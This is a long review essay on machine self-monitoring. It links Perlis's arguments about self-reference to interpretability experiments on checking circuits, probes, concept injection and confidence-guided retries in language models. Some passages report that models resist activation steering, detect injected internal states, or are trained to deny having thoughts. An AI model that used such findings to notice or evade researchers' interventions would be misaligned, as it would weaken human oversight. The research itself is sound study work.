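Perlis distinguishes two ways in which a system can refer to its own activity. In hierarchical reference, whatever does the referring is separate from what it refers to. In "loopy" reference, a term adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, the two can be the same.

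Tarski's solution to the liar paradox, which Nelson borrowed, is a hierarchy of languages, $L_1, L_2, L_3$ and so on, in which the sentences of each language can refer only to things in the language below.

English can describe itself and is not divided into levels. For example, "This sentence has five words" is about itself and is true. Perlis objects that Tarski's hierarchy of languages rules out harmless sentences like this one along with the liar sentence. The hierarchy also rules out harmless pairs, such as "The sentence below has seven words" followed by "The sentence above has six words", where the first is false and the second is true.

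MIDCA resembles Tarski's ladder, because its meta-level refers to the object level and not to itself. Active logic is more like English, since sentences about the museum and sentences about beliefs are on the same list. A sentence can also refer to itself by description, for instance as the first sentence inferred at step 5. The formal semantics of active logic does contain a kind of ladder, because Anderson and colleagues build their language of belief in stages, each of which can name sentences from the stage below. This lets them represent an agent that believes it once believed something, without giving the agent a separate mechanism for each stage.

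### The danger of too much separation

Perlis argues that if one part of a hierarchical system monitors another without any self-reference, the parts are "in effect distinct systems, passing information between them". The monitor represents the other part but not itself, and the other part does not represent the monitor, so nothing in the hierarchy observes itself. Perlis allows an exception if the information concerns both levels, because the hierarchy then contains a loop.

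Combined with Comte's objection, this creates a dilemma. Observation seems impossible if the observer and the observed are identical, but if they are separate, the observer sees something other than itself.

A program can separate its reasoning from its monitoring in time. Active logic uses the same rules to form a belief and to examine it a step later, so it needs no separate component for monitoring, and it can still examine the beliefs listed at the earlier step. Perlis could reply that this is knowledge of a past self, and he does say that reasoning about one's past, or even one's present, is not yet reasoning about one's very self. But knowledge of its past is enough for a system to detect its own error, because the error is something it has already done.

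Another reply is that the "self" in self-monitoring is the whole system and not the monitor. Perlis rejected this kind of answer in *Consciousness as Self-Function* (1997), arguing that a hierarchy of selves, each referring to the one below, takes nothing to be its own, and that attributing awareness to the whole system leaves unexplained how the whole could be aware. This is a reasonable complaint about consciousness, his subject, but error detection can be explained at the level of the whole system, because the errors affect what the system does and the monitor's findings change what it does next. A pacemaker works in many patients, but once implanted, it is part of how one body regulates its heartbeat. The metacognitive loop can likewise be part of a self-monitoring system even though it would work with another host.

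This reply may seem too generous, because it would count a teacher and pupil together as monitoring themselves when the teacher corrects the pupil's sums. The teacher receives information from the pupil and changes what the pupil does. The pupil alone would not count. This is less odd than it sounds, because whether a system monitors itself depends on what the system includes.

Perlis makes a better argument with a story from the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper who was spilling it, and eventually realised that he was that shopper. Perry had accurate information about the culprit but could not act on it properly until he knew it was about him. Similarly, a robot that hears that robot 17 is leaking oil needs to know whether it is robot 17. But this problem arises only when information could be about someone else. MIDCA's trace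 always comes from its own object level, and its corrections always go back there, so this connection lets MIDCA correct itself without having to work out, as Perry did, whom the information is about.

Perlis also argues that separate levels lead to an infinite regress. A robot that must order a new arm within a day cannot spend too long planning how, so it needs to monitor its planning. Monitoring also takes time, so it would need its own monitor, and so on. Perlis concludes that the robot must treat all of this as one system reasoning about itself, including about that reasoning. He has no precise definition of this "strong self-reference", and in 2008 he said that neither active logic nor the metacognitive loop had achieved it.

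A clock is a simpler way to stop the regress. Suppose a robot has an hour, plans for ten minutes at a time, and then spends two minutes deciding whether to continue. If its monitor counted only the planning time, it would allow six rounds, which take 72 minutes. With a clock, the monitor could stop after five rounds, when the hour was up. The clock includes the time spent on monitoring, even though the monitor does not reason about itself. Active logic's clock rule has the same effect, because Now advances at every step, whatever the program is reasoning about. The time on the clock is also information about both levels, so it falls under Perlis's own exception.

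His argument does apply to a monitor that never feeds its findings back into the process it monitors. If the metacognitive loop reported a host's failures only to an engineer, the host would not be monitoring itself.

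## Finding the parts of a transformer that check

MIDCA's designers know where its meta-level is because they wrote it, but if a transformer has a part that checks answers, nobody designed it, and researchers have to find it by experiment. They look for components that affect whether the model accepts or rejects an answer, then test whether the model can still solve problems without those components.

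### Copying activations between runs

The basic experiment is activation patching, in which researchers copy a component's activation, meaning its output for a particular input, from one run of a network into another. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave models short word problems with worked solutions. In one prompt, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more, and the solution states that 5 + 8 = 16 and that Jane has 13 apples. A second prompt is identical except that it states the correct sum, 5 + 8 = 13. The model calls the first solution invalid and the second valid.

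To test one attention head, a researcher saves its activation from the first run and substitutes it in the second. If the model is now more likely to answer "invalid", the head's output affects the answer.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the component is necessary. Suppose a neuron signals a mismatch only when one head supplies the last digit of the sum and another supplies the last digit of the answer. Restoring the neuron's output brings back the verdict "invalid", but restoring either head alone does not. Disrupting any of the three removes the verdict. A search for sufficient components would therefore find the neuron but miss both heads.

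Patching can also miss a component. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the copied activation may not fit the rest of the new run, that several circuits may do the same job, and that a behaviour may depend on a pattern spread over many activations. It counts a circuit as well supported when patching restores the behaviour, disabling the circuit destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples.

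### From single components to circuits

An edge is a connection in a circuit from one component to a later one that uses its output. Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one of the models Bertolazzi and colleagues studied, has 84,715 edges at every token position, and patching them individually would take one run per edge.

Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the output is to each component's input. The estimated effect of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

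$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{u,v} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_{v}\, m,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts, and $m$ measures the behaviour. In the apple problem, $m$ could be the logit of "invalid" minus the logit of "valid", a logit being the score a token gets before the network converts scores into probabilities. The gradient $\nabla_v\, m$ is the sensitivity of $m$ to the input of $v$. An edge scores highly if its signal differs between the prompts and the verdict is sensitive to that difference.

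The method assumes that effects are linear, so its estimates can be badly wrong. If $m = x^2$ and $x$ rises from 0 to 1, then $m$ rises by 1, but the slope at 0 is zero and so is the estimate. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) used a refinement that averages the slope at several points between the two inputs. In the example, the slopes at 0, 0.5 and 1 are 0, 1 and 2, which average to the correct answer of 1. Even the refined method ranks edges better than it measures their effects.

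Researchers then keep the highest-scoring edges, replace the signals on all the others with signals from the second prompt, and see how much of the behaviour remains. A common measure is faithfulness,

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing},$$

where $m$ is the full model's score, $m_C$ is the circuit's, and $m_\varnothing$ is the score with every signal replaced. If these are 4, 3.4 and −2, the faithfulness is 5.4/6, or 0.9.

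A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still fail to reproduce most of the model's errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined circuits that let GPT-2 small, an early language model, complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to". Four circuits chose the same name as the full model on 97% or more of the prompts it got right, but on only 11–42% of those it got wrong, where they mostly gave the correct name instead. Restoring some omitted attention heads to one circuit raised its match with the model's errors from 14% to 75% on new prompts, and lowered its match on the rest by less than half a percentage point. A circuit that reproduces a model's successful checks may likewise omit whatever makes other checks fail.

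### Disabling components

Ablation means disabling a component, either by setting its output to zero or by replacing it with an average or with the component's output on another prompt. Zeroing is the crudest method. Hanna and colleagues point out that activations are rarely zero, so zeroing them can put the network into an abnormal state and harm its performance even if the component has no role in the task.

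Ablation can also make a component look unimportant when it isn't. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, by Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), describes earlier work on backup heads, which stay largely inactive until researchers disable the heads that normally perform the same function. A model may therefore keep an ability after losing the components it usually relies on.

To find out whether checking is separable from solving, researchers have to measure both each time they disable part of the model. If disabling one set of heads stops a model from rejecting wrong answers, but it solves problems as well as before, that is evidence that solving does not need those heads. However, checking may just be more easily disrupted by slight damage. The evidence that the two are separable is much stronger if disabling a second set of components stops the model from solving problems but not from checking answers.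 Researchers also need to disable the same number of random components for comparison, and to keep the chosen components disabled during both solving and checking.

### Measuring overlap

Another approach is to find one circuit for checking and one for solving, and then count the edges they share. The usual measure is intersection over union,

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

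which is the number of shared edges divided by the number that belong to either circuit. Circuits of different sizes score low even if one contains the other. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Bertolazzi and colleagues found a circuit of 245 edges for detecting errors in a sum and one of 53 edges for detecting errors in a final answer. They share 49 edges, so their intersection over union is 49/249, or 0.20. Dividing by the size of the smaller circuit instead gives 0.92.

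A low overlap is hard to interpret without a baseline. Hanna and colleagues compared ten tasks, such as making verbs agree with subjects and naming capital cities, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters (weights). The median overlap between two tasks was 0.11. Even naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital, which are almost the same task, overlapped by only 0.43. Most pairs of behaviours therefore have largely different circuits, and an overlap of 0.11 between checking and solving would mean they are no more separate than a typical pair.

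Two circuits for a single task can overlap even less. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a second circuit while penalising reuse of the first circuit's edges. They used the same kind of sentence completion as Zhang, Geng and colleagues, and found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that each chose the right name every time. The two circuits shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Edge attribution patching also gave different circuits when the researchers changed only the names in the prompts. I therefore think low overlap alone can never establish that two mechanisms are separate.

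Cross-task faithfulness, a more direct measure, tests how well the circuit for one task performs another. Using it, Hanna and colleagues found that grammatical tasks formed a group distinct from tasks involving reasoning or facts, a division that did not appear in the edge overlaps. A suspected checker could be tested the same way, by seeing whether its circuit can also solve the problems.

### Four small models and a missing sum

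Bertolazzi and colleagues applied these methods to four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They generated problems from eight templates, and each problem required adding two single-digit numbers with a two-digit sum. The prompt contained a worked solution, and the model had to say immediately whether it was valid. The models had not written these solutions, so the experiment tested checking in general, not strictly self-checking.

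The researchers put a wrong number in the sum, in the final answer or in both. When both were wrong, the two numbers matched, as in "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples". A model scored only if it rejected the faulty solution and accepted the correct solution to the same problem.

| Model | Error in the sum only | Error in the answer only | Matching errors in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 59% | 12% |
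| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 86% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 90% | 89% | 41% |

The collapse in the last column follows from how the models check. For each template and each kind of single error, Bertolazzi and colleagues used edge attribution patching on 5,000 pairs of prompts that the model had judged correctly. They added edges until the circuit reproduced 99–101% of the model's preference for the right verdict. This took 100 to 900 edges, less than 0.1% of the total, mostly in the middle layers at the position of the final answer.

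Some of the attention heads there compare digits, giving a digit of the sum a high weight when the corresponding digit of the final answer matches it. If the sum is 16 but the final answer is 13, they respond to the two 1s but not to the 6 and the 3. Bertolazzi and colleagues call these "consistency heads" and found them in all four models. These heads can't detect an error that appears in both the sum and the answer, because the digits still match.

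To test whether these heads control the verdict, the researchers gave the models prompts with matching errors. In a few consistency heads (six in Qwen-2.5-1.5B), they replaced the attention patterns with patterns from prompts where only the sum was wrong. All four models then detected many more of the errors. The researchers also multiplied the substituted patterns by more than three, so the result shows that the heads can determine the verdict but doesn't show how much they contribute at their normal strength.

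When the prompt stopped at "5 + 8 =", all the models predicted the right sum every time, so they did not fail because the addition was too hard. The circuits for this calculation were mostly in the higher layers. Bertolazzi and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from a network's hidden states, to identify the correct sum in prompts that contained a wrong one. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers. Those layers therefore contained the information that 5 + 8 is 13, even though the sum in the prompt was 16 and the model usually approved it.

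Attention heads can read only what lower layers have computed. A consistency head in layer 12 therefore cannot use a sum that first appears in layer 20, even if the network computed it many tokens ago.

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by making the information available in an earlier layer. They took Qwen-2.5-1.5B's hidden state from layer 22 at the first digit of the stated sum and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on matching errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with no marked loss on prompts where only the sum was wrong. The other Qwen model and Phi-3-Mini also improved significantly. Llama-3.2-3B improved only modestly, which they attribute to the simplicity of the method. Before this change, Phi-3-Mini was the best at detecting matching errors, and it was the only model whose middle layers gave significant probe accuracy. That fits the explanation,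 but it is a single case.

A separate check can thus fail because it is disconnected from the calculation it checks. In Fleming and Daw's analysis, the confidence state must carry information about the correct answer that the decision lacked. The network here has that information, but not where the verdict is determined. Connecting the two processes helped, and separating them further would not have. A reasoning model might make this connection by writing the calculation out again, because its lowest layers can then use the new digits in every later pass. The models in this experiment had no chance to do so.

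The evidence that checking and adding use different parts is weaker than the evidence about why the check fails. Bertolazzi and colleagues report how much their two error-detection circuits overlap, but not how much either overlaps with the addition circuit, or whether the models can still add with the consistency heads disabled. They mainly compare which layers the circuits are in, but Chen and colleagues found that even two circuits for the same task can be distributed very differently across layers. The probes and the transfer from layer 22 are more convincing because they test where the network has the sum and what happens when that information reaches the check.

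### Three heads in a number game

Lee and colleagues studied a model checking its own attempts at CountDown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. At each layer, they trained a probe to tell from the hidden state just before the verdict whether the attempt had hit the target. The probes were usually more than 90% accurate after the first few layers. The hidden states therefore contain the information, but a probe reads it from outside, like Nelson and Narens's spy. So Lee and colleagues also added the direction the probe had found to the model's hidden states. In one of their examples, with a target of 46, the model then accepted a total of 52 and announced success. They give only a few such examples and treat them as a side experiment.

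To find the heads involved, the researchers looked at moments when the model had just reached the right total. At those moments, 33 of its 576 attention heads put at least a tenth of their attention on the target number in the question. The researchers then took 300 problems that the model had solved and approved, and disabled those 33 heads each time it was about to give a verdict. With the heads disabled, the model approved almost none of its correct solutions.

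Some feed-forward units in the later layers make words such as "success" more likely. To narrow the set of 33 heads, Lee and colleagues ranked them by how strongly their weights would activate these units, then disabled them one after another until checking failed. Disabling three heads, all in layer 17, was enough. Without them, most of the feed-forward units became almost inactive, and the model rejected correct solutions and kept trying combinations indefinitely.

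Other ways of ranking the heads gave sets of 8, 15 and 17 heads that had the same effect as these three, though one head in layer 17 appears in every set. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the three heads as a critical component rather than the full circuit.

The researchers disabled the three heads only when a verdict was due, after the model had written its equations, so this experiment does not show that the model can solve problems without them. Heads that attend to the target might also help the model choose which numbers to combine next, since a player who has reached 74 and needs 28 has reason to subtract. To find out, researchers would have to disable the heads throughout and check whether the model's arithmetic and its choice of attempts got worse.

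Like consistency heads, the CountDown heads compare one written number with another. They are more reliable because their target is correct by definition, whereas the number a consistency head compares against may be wrong.

### Larger models and other kinds of checking

Checking was harder to disable in a larger model. Lee and colleagues repeated their experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, after showing it five solved examples of the game. Using a lower attention threshold, they found 552 relevant heads out of 1,920. The smallest set they found that stopped the model from initially approving a correct solution had 351 heads, or 18% of the total, compared with 0.5% in the small model. Even with those heads disabled, the larger model usually corrected itself after labeling a correct solution wrong, writing something like "Wait, 68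 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Lee and colleagues suspect that it has a larger checking circuit. Training on a single game may have concentrated the small model's checking in a few heads, since disabling the same three heads was also less effective in its base model.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied more varied mathematics in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*. They split a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's chains of thought into steps and used keywords such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" to separate checking, backtracking and similar steps from straightforward reasoning. Probes on some attention heads distinguished the two kinds of step with more than 85% accuracy. Altering the 7% of heads with the most accurate probes changed how many checking, backtracking and similar steps the model wrote, while altering the 7% with the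 least accurate probes made little difference.

In one example, the unaltered model took 17 steps, weakening the behaviour reduced this to 12, and strengthening it increased it to 45. The final answer was correct each time. On one set of competition problems, a refined method of suppressing the behaviour shortened the text by 37.6% and raised accuracy by 17.5%. The model can evidently still solve problems with fewer of these steps, which is some evidence that they are separable from solving. But the keywords do not distinguish a check from a change of plan, and a head that predicts the word "Wait" may play no part in finding a mistake.

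In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in this group of studies. They asked it to explain something, such as how to calculate probabilities, while pushing its hidden states towards an unrelated topic, such as body positions. The model usually wrote about the wrong topic, but in 3.8% of its responses it broke off, started again and gave a better answer. Four smaller models did this less than 1% of the time.

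McKenzie and colleagues then identified 26 internal features whose activity differed between answers paired with their own questions and answers paired with other questions. Setting these features to zero cut the share of responses with a fresh start from 7.4% to 5.5%. The average quality of first attempts hardly changed, going from 26.3 to 27.4 points out of 100. Disabling random features did not reduce fresh starts.

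This comes closer to the separability test than the other studies because it measures both the correction and the work. But the researchers deliberately made the disturbance strong enough to cause poor first attempts, and unchanged scores on poor answers do not show that good reasoning would survive. Three-quarters of the fresh starts also remained. McKenzie and colleagues decline to call the features error detectors because about half of them were more active when the text was on topic. An undisturbed model also corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases when they gave it an off-topic opening to continue, so the text alone can prompt a correction.

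None of these experiments shows how current leading models check their work. Hanna and colleagues studied models only up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, because finding circuits in larger models required too much memory and computing power. Lee and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model already differed from their small one on the same game. The tasks are also narrow, since the text in both the apple problems and CountDown includes a number that the model can compare with its result. A question about the date of a treaty usually includes no such number, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training to check its answer. Lee and colleagues expect the hidden states to behave similarly in such cases, but they do not know which components would be responsible.

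## Testing whether the check reads and changes the model's own processing

The checking circuits that researchers have found in transformers mostly compare one written number with another. Anyone who read the text could make the same comparison, so these circuits don't show whether a model monitors its own processing. That depends on whether information about the processing reaches the check and whether its result changes what the model does.

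### Written text and hidden states

A model that checks "17 × 4 = 58" could use the written text or the hidden states behind it. The hidden states might also show how close the model came to writing "68", which someone with only the transcript cannot see. That information would help the model decide whether to recheck the step.

A network computes its hidden states from the text using fixed weights, so they are not strictly private, and a copy of the network that processed the same text would produce the same states. Still, they contain information that a reader without the network lacks. Showing that a model uses this information is hard, because a good enough reader could in principle infer from the text almost anything the model reports about its hidden states. The most informative experiments therefore change the hidden states directly and keep the text the same.

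A check of the text can reasonably count as monitoring too. Nelson and Narens require that information about the object level reach the meta-level, but they do not restrict how it gets there. In a reasoning model, every later pass depends on the chain of thought, so a model that rereads a step is inspecting an intermediate state of its own calculation. People similarly learn how well they know a list of words by testing themselves on it. Liu and colleagues take this broad view of monitoring in their survey.

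A check that reads only the written answer would work equally well on a sum someone else had written. Like Fleming and Daw's postdecisional model, it does not need to represent the process that produced the answer. It can therefore meet the framework's requirement for monitoring without meeting its requirement for a model of the object level. Evidence that a language model reads its own hidden states would better support the claim that it meets the second requirement.

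### Probes that read correctness

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's hidden states contain information about whether its answer is correct. They studied six open reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of logic puzzles. Reasoning models often reach an answer and then try again, so one chain of thought can contain several intermediate answers. The researchers split each chain wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt, and used another language model to judge whether each intermediate answer was correct. They then trained a probe to predict that judgment from the last layer's hidden state at the end of each attempt.

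The measure of success was the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. This probability was about 0.7 or higher for every model and problem set, and above 0.9 for the largest Qwen-based model on competition mathematics. The probe's scores were also fairly accurate as estimates of the probability that an answer was correct. In most cases, they differed from the actual share of correct answers by less than 0.1 on average.

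The probes transferred well between two of the mathematics sets but less reliably to other material. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a probe trained on grade-school mathematics scored 0.82 on that material but 0.56 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on the puzzles scored 0.67 on them. The probes may therefore detect signs of correctness that are specific to one kind of problem, such as how hard the question is. Comparing the probes with a classifier that reads only the text would show how much of the information is available without the hidden states.

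Some of the information is present before the model has written its answer. For the same 8-billion-parameter model, a probe's accuracy was 79% at the end of an attempt and 14 points lower a tenth of the way through. These figures are less impressive than they look, because about 77% of the model's intermediate answers were correct, so always guessing "correct" would have scored nearly as well. The ranking measure, which does not have this problem, was 0.84 at the end of an attempt.

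To find out whether the model used the information, Zhang and colleagues stopped it at the first intermediate answer that the probe gave a high enough probability of being correct. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 0.85, accuracy was 88.2% and the model wrote 24% fewer. When it wasn't stopped, the model had kept working after its hidden states already indicated that the answer was right.

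A probe's success shows only that the information is present, since a probe is in the position of Nelson and Narens's spy. In this experiment, the probe reads a vector from the last layer, which can affect the model's later work only through the next token. The same information may exist in lower layers, as it did in the model that Lee and colleagues studied, but a probe on the last layer does not establish this. The early stopping experiment shows that the model does not fully use the information when deciding whether to continue, though it may still use some of it, for instance to reject wrong answers.

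### Teaching a model to report a direction

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, asked models to report their hidden states themselves. They borrowed the method from neurofeedback, in which people watch a signal computed from their own brain activity and learn to change it. The researchers gave a model short first-person descriptions of moral or immoral behaviour. For each sentence, they averaged the model's hidden states at one layer into a single vector $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ and computed a score along a chosen direction $\mathbf{w}$,

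$$s = \mathbf{w}^\top \bar{\mathbf{h}}.$$

The researchers turned the score into a label of 0 or 1 and showed the model many labeled sentences. The model then had to predict the label of a new sentence.

One of the directions best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, which are ranked by how much of the variation in the hidden states they account for. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model predicted labels better as it saw more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and better on components that account for the most variation than on those that account for little. It still performed well below the theoretical maximum. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can report only a small part of what their hidden states contain.

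However, the task does not require a model to consult its hidden states. A person who saw enough sentences about theft labelled 0 and about kindness labelled 1 could guess the next sentence's label from the sentence's meaning. Lindsey (2026) makes this objection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. It has less force for principal components that have no obvious meaning, but their labels still depend on the sentences, so a model could learn the pattern from the text alone. Ji-An and colleagues say that their method does not reveal abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples. They value it for specifying exactly which internal activity a report is meant to describe.

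### Injecting a concept

Lindsey set four conditions for saying that a model is aware of an internal state. The model's description of the state must be accurate. The description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. This influence must run inside the network and not through words the model has already written, a condition Lindsey calls internality. Finally, the model must register the state as its own before describing it. A model could fail this last condition if researchers pushed it towards the word "bread" and asked what it was thinking about. It might write "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to begin, and then add "bread" only because of the push.

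To create a state whose content was known in advance, Lindsey recorded a model's hidden states as it was about to talk about a word, and subtracted the average for other words. This gave a vector $\mathbf{v}_c$ for the concept $c$. Lindsey then added the vector to the hidden states at one layer while the model answered a question,

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}_c,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The prompt explained that researchers might inject a thought and asked the model whether it detected one and what it was about. The text was the same with and without an injection, so nobody could have answered by reading it.

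On about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, an earlier Anthropic model, reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. But when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

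These injections continued while the model wrote its answer, so they do not show that it can look back at earlier hidden states, but another of Lindsey's experiments does. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, this time adding the vector for "bread" to the hidden states at the sentence, before the reply. The model more often claimed that it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes invented a reason. Adding the vector after the reply had no such effect.

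This comes close to what Mill called direct knowledge, because the model's judgment of its own output depended on a record of its earlier processing. However, the model was judging whether it had intended the word, not whether the word was correct. The effect was also strongest at a different layer from the one that worked best in the detection experiment. Lindsey infers that several narrow mechanisms are at work, but did not directly demonstrate the fourth condition, that the model represents the state as its own.

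### What the follow-ups found

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections but named the right concept in only 13.9% of trials. The figures for Llama were 31.7% and 12.9%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying it. Nozari's smoke detector for speech errors works in a similar way.

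Lederman and Mahowald's control questions weaken the result at some layers. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that *another* model had received one as to say that it had itself. Even at a layer where this did not happen, strong injections led Qwen to report the feeling of having hands in 29% of its coherent answers. Qwen said yes more often than this when asked about its own injected thoughts, so Lederman and Mahowald think that it does detect some injections at those layers. But a single "yes" is weak evidence that it has detected one.

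*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. By default, a set of features in the later layers pushes the model towards answering "no". An injection activates many features in the layers just after it, and these suppress the later features. When the researchers reset the later features to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relied on largely different parts of the network. The base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so the ability to tell the difference seems to come from later training.

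That training also hides some of the ability, because models learn to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A model's failure to report a state is therefore poor evidence that no information about it reached the later layers.

The same article describes an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and others that tests whether later passes can detect a change made in an earlier one. They injected a concept into a Qwen model only during the first turn of a conversation and asked about it in the next, so the model could detect the injection only by using the hidden states stored from the first turn. It detected the injection in 0.3% of cases with an ordinary prompt and in 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how such introspection could work.

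Together, these experiments show that information about altered hidden states can reach a model's answers without passing through the text. They do not show that a reasoning model uses this route to catch an arithmetic error. An injected concept is a disturbance from outside the network, often a strong one, whereas the network produces the state behind an error like "17 × 4 = 58" through its normal processing, and that state may not look unusual.

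### Changing internal states on request

The downward flow is easiest to demonstrate when the model is asked to produce it. Ji-An and colleagues showed models up to 256 labelled sentences and told them to imitate one of the labels. When the models could write their own sentence, their hidden states moved in the requested direction, most strongly along the moral direction. But a model that writes a moral sentence will have the hidden states that go with one, so the researchers also ran the test with sentences fixed in advance. The hidden states still moved, but much less.

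Lindsey found a similar effect by telling models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The models' hidden states represented the word more strongly than when they were told *not* to think about it. In Opus 4.1, the representation faded by the last layer, so it did not show up in what the model wrote.

Control in Nelson and Narens's sense requires a loop, in which what the model learns about its own work determines what it does next. Neither experiment shows this, because the instruction came from the user and not from the model's monitoring. The control was also imprecise. Ji-An and colleagues found that, for several of the directions with the most variation, the hidden states usually moved further along a direction when the prompt targeted a different one than when it targeted that direction.

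### Confidence that does not guide effort

In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) looked for that loop in nine models, using terms from Nelson and Narens. Before solving a problem, each model rated its feeling of knowing from 0 to 1. Afterwards it rated its confidence in the answer on the same scale. The paper calls this second rating a judgment of learning, although the models were not predicting later recall. Both ratings predicted whether the answer was correct, but the length of the models' reasoning did not consistently rise or fall with their confidence.

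This is suggestive, but length is a rough measure of control because more work is not always the best response to low confidence. Nelson and Leonesio's students spent extra time on hard items but recalled very little more, so a model that gave up on a hopeless problem might be controlling its effort well.

Cao and colleagues then built the missing loop outside the model, in a program they call a harness. It collects the two ratings and uses a small classifier, fitted to 100 practice problems, to decide whether to accept the answer or ask for another attempt. On a new attempt, the model is given its earlier answers and the reasons for its doubts, but not its earlier reasoning, which might lead it into the same mistake. If there are several attempts, the model chooses among them without seeing the confidence ratings. They tested the harness with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,859 difficult questions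 in science, programming and visual reasoning.

| Method | Correct answers | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| One attempt, then self-criticism and revision | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Four attempts, with a model choosing the answer | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The harness did better than making four attempts at every question, at about half the cost. Most of the gain came from questions where the model had low confidence after its first attempt. Accuracy on those questions rose from 16% to 42%, while accuracy on high-confidence questions fell slightly, from 67% to 64%.

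It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the self-assessments. In a smaller test with 100 questions, the harness answered 47.0% correctly, compared with 45.7% when the program retried questions at random with the same average number of attempts. The 95% interval for the harness ran from 37% to 57%, which is too wide to show a difference between the two methods. Sonnet 4.6 was also the only one of the nine models whose ratings met all of the researchers' standards for ranking answers and matching actual accuracy.

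If the ratings do help, Sonnet 4.6 has useful information about its own performance that it does not fully act on by itself. The combined system meets the requirement for control, but the harness supplies much of that control, just as the metacognitive loop guided its host programs. Models can also act on their own checks. When Lee and colleagues disabled the checking heads in their small model, it kept searching after it had found the solution, so the check's result normally determined whether the search stopped.

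### A battery for monitoring and control

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 questions on topics from word learning to attention. On five of the six tasks, each model could keep or withdraw its answer after giving it, much as people could choose which answers to volunteer in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments. The main measure is

$$\Delta = P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{right}).$$

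A model that withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones scores 0.4. A model that withdraws all of its answers, or none of them, scores zero.

Eight models averaged at least 15 points, with Sonnet 4.6 highest at 39.4. Five kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91–99% of its answers, although on four of the tasks every answer was correct. The most accurate models were often not the most selective.

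Withdrawing an answer requires both monitoring and a decision to act on it, so a score of zero does not show which is missing. Cacioli describes the models that kept every answer as consistent with monitoring without control, but they may not have detected the doubtful answers at all. Cao and colleagues' approach separates monitoring from control more clearly because it measures confidence and effort independently.

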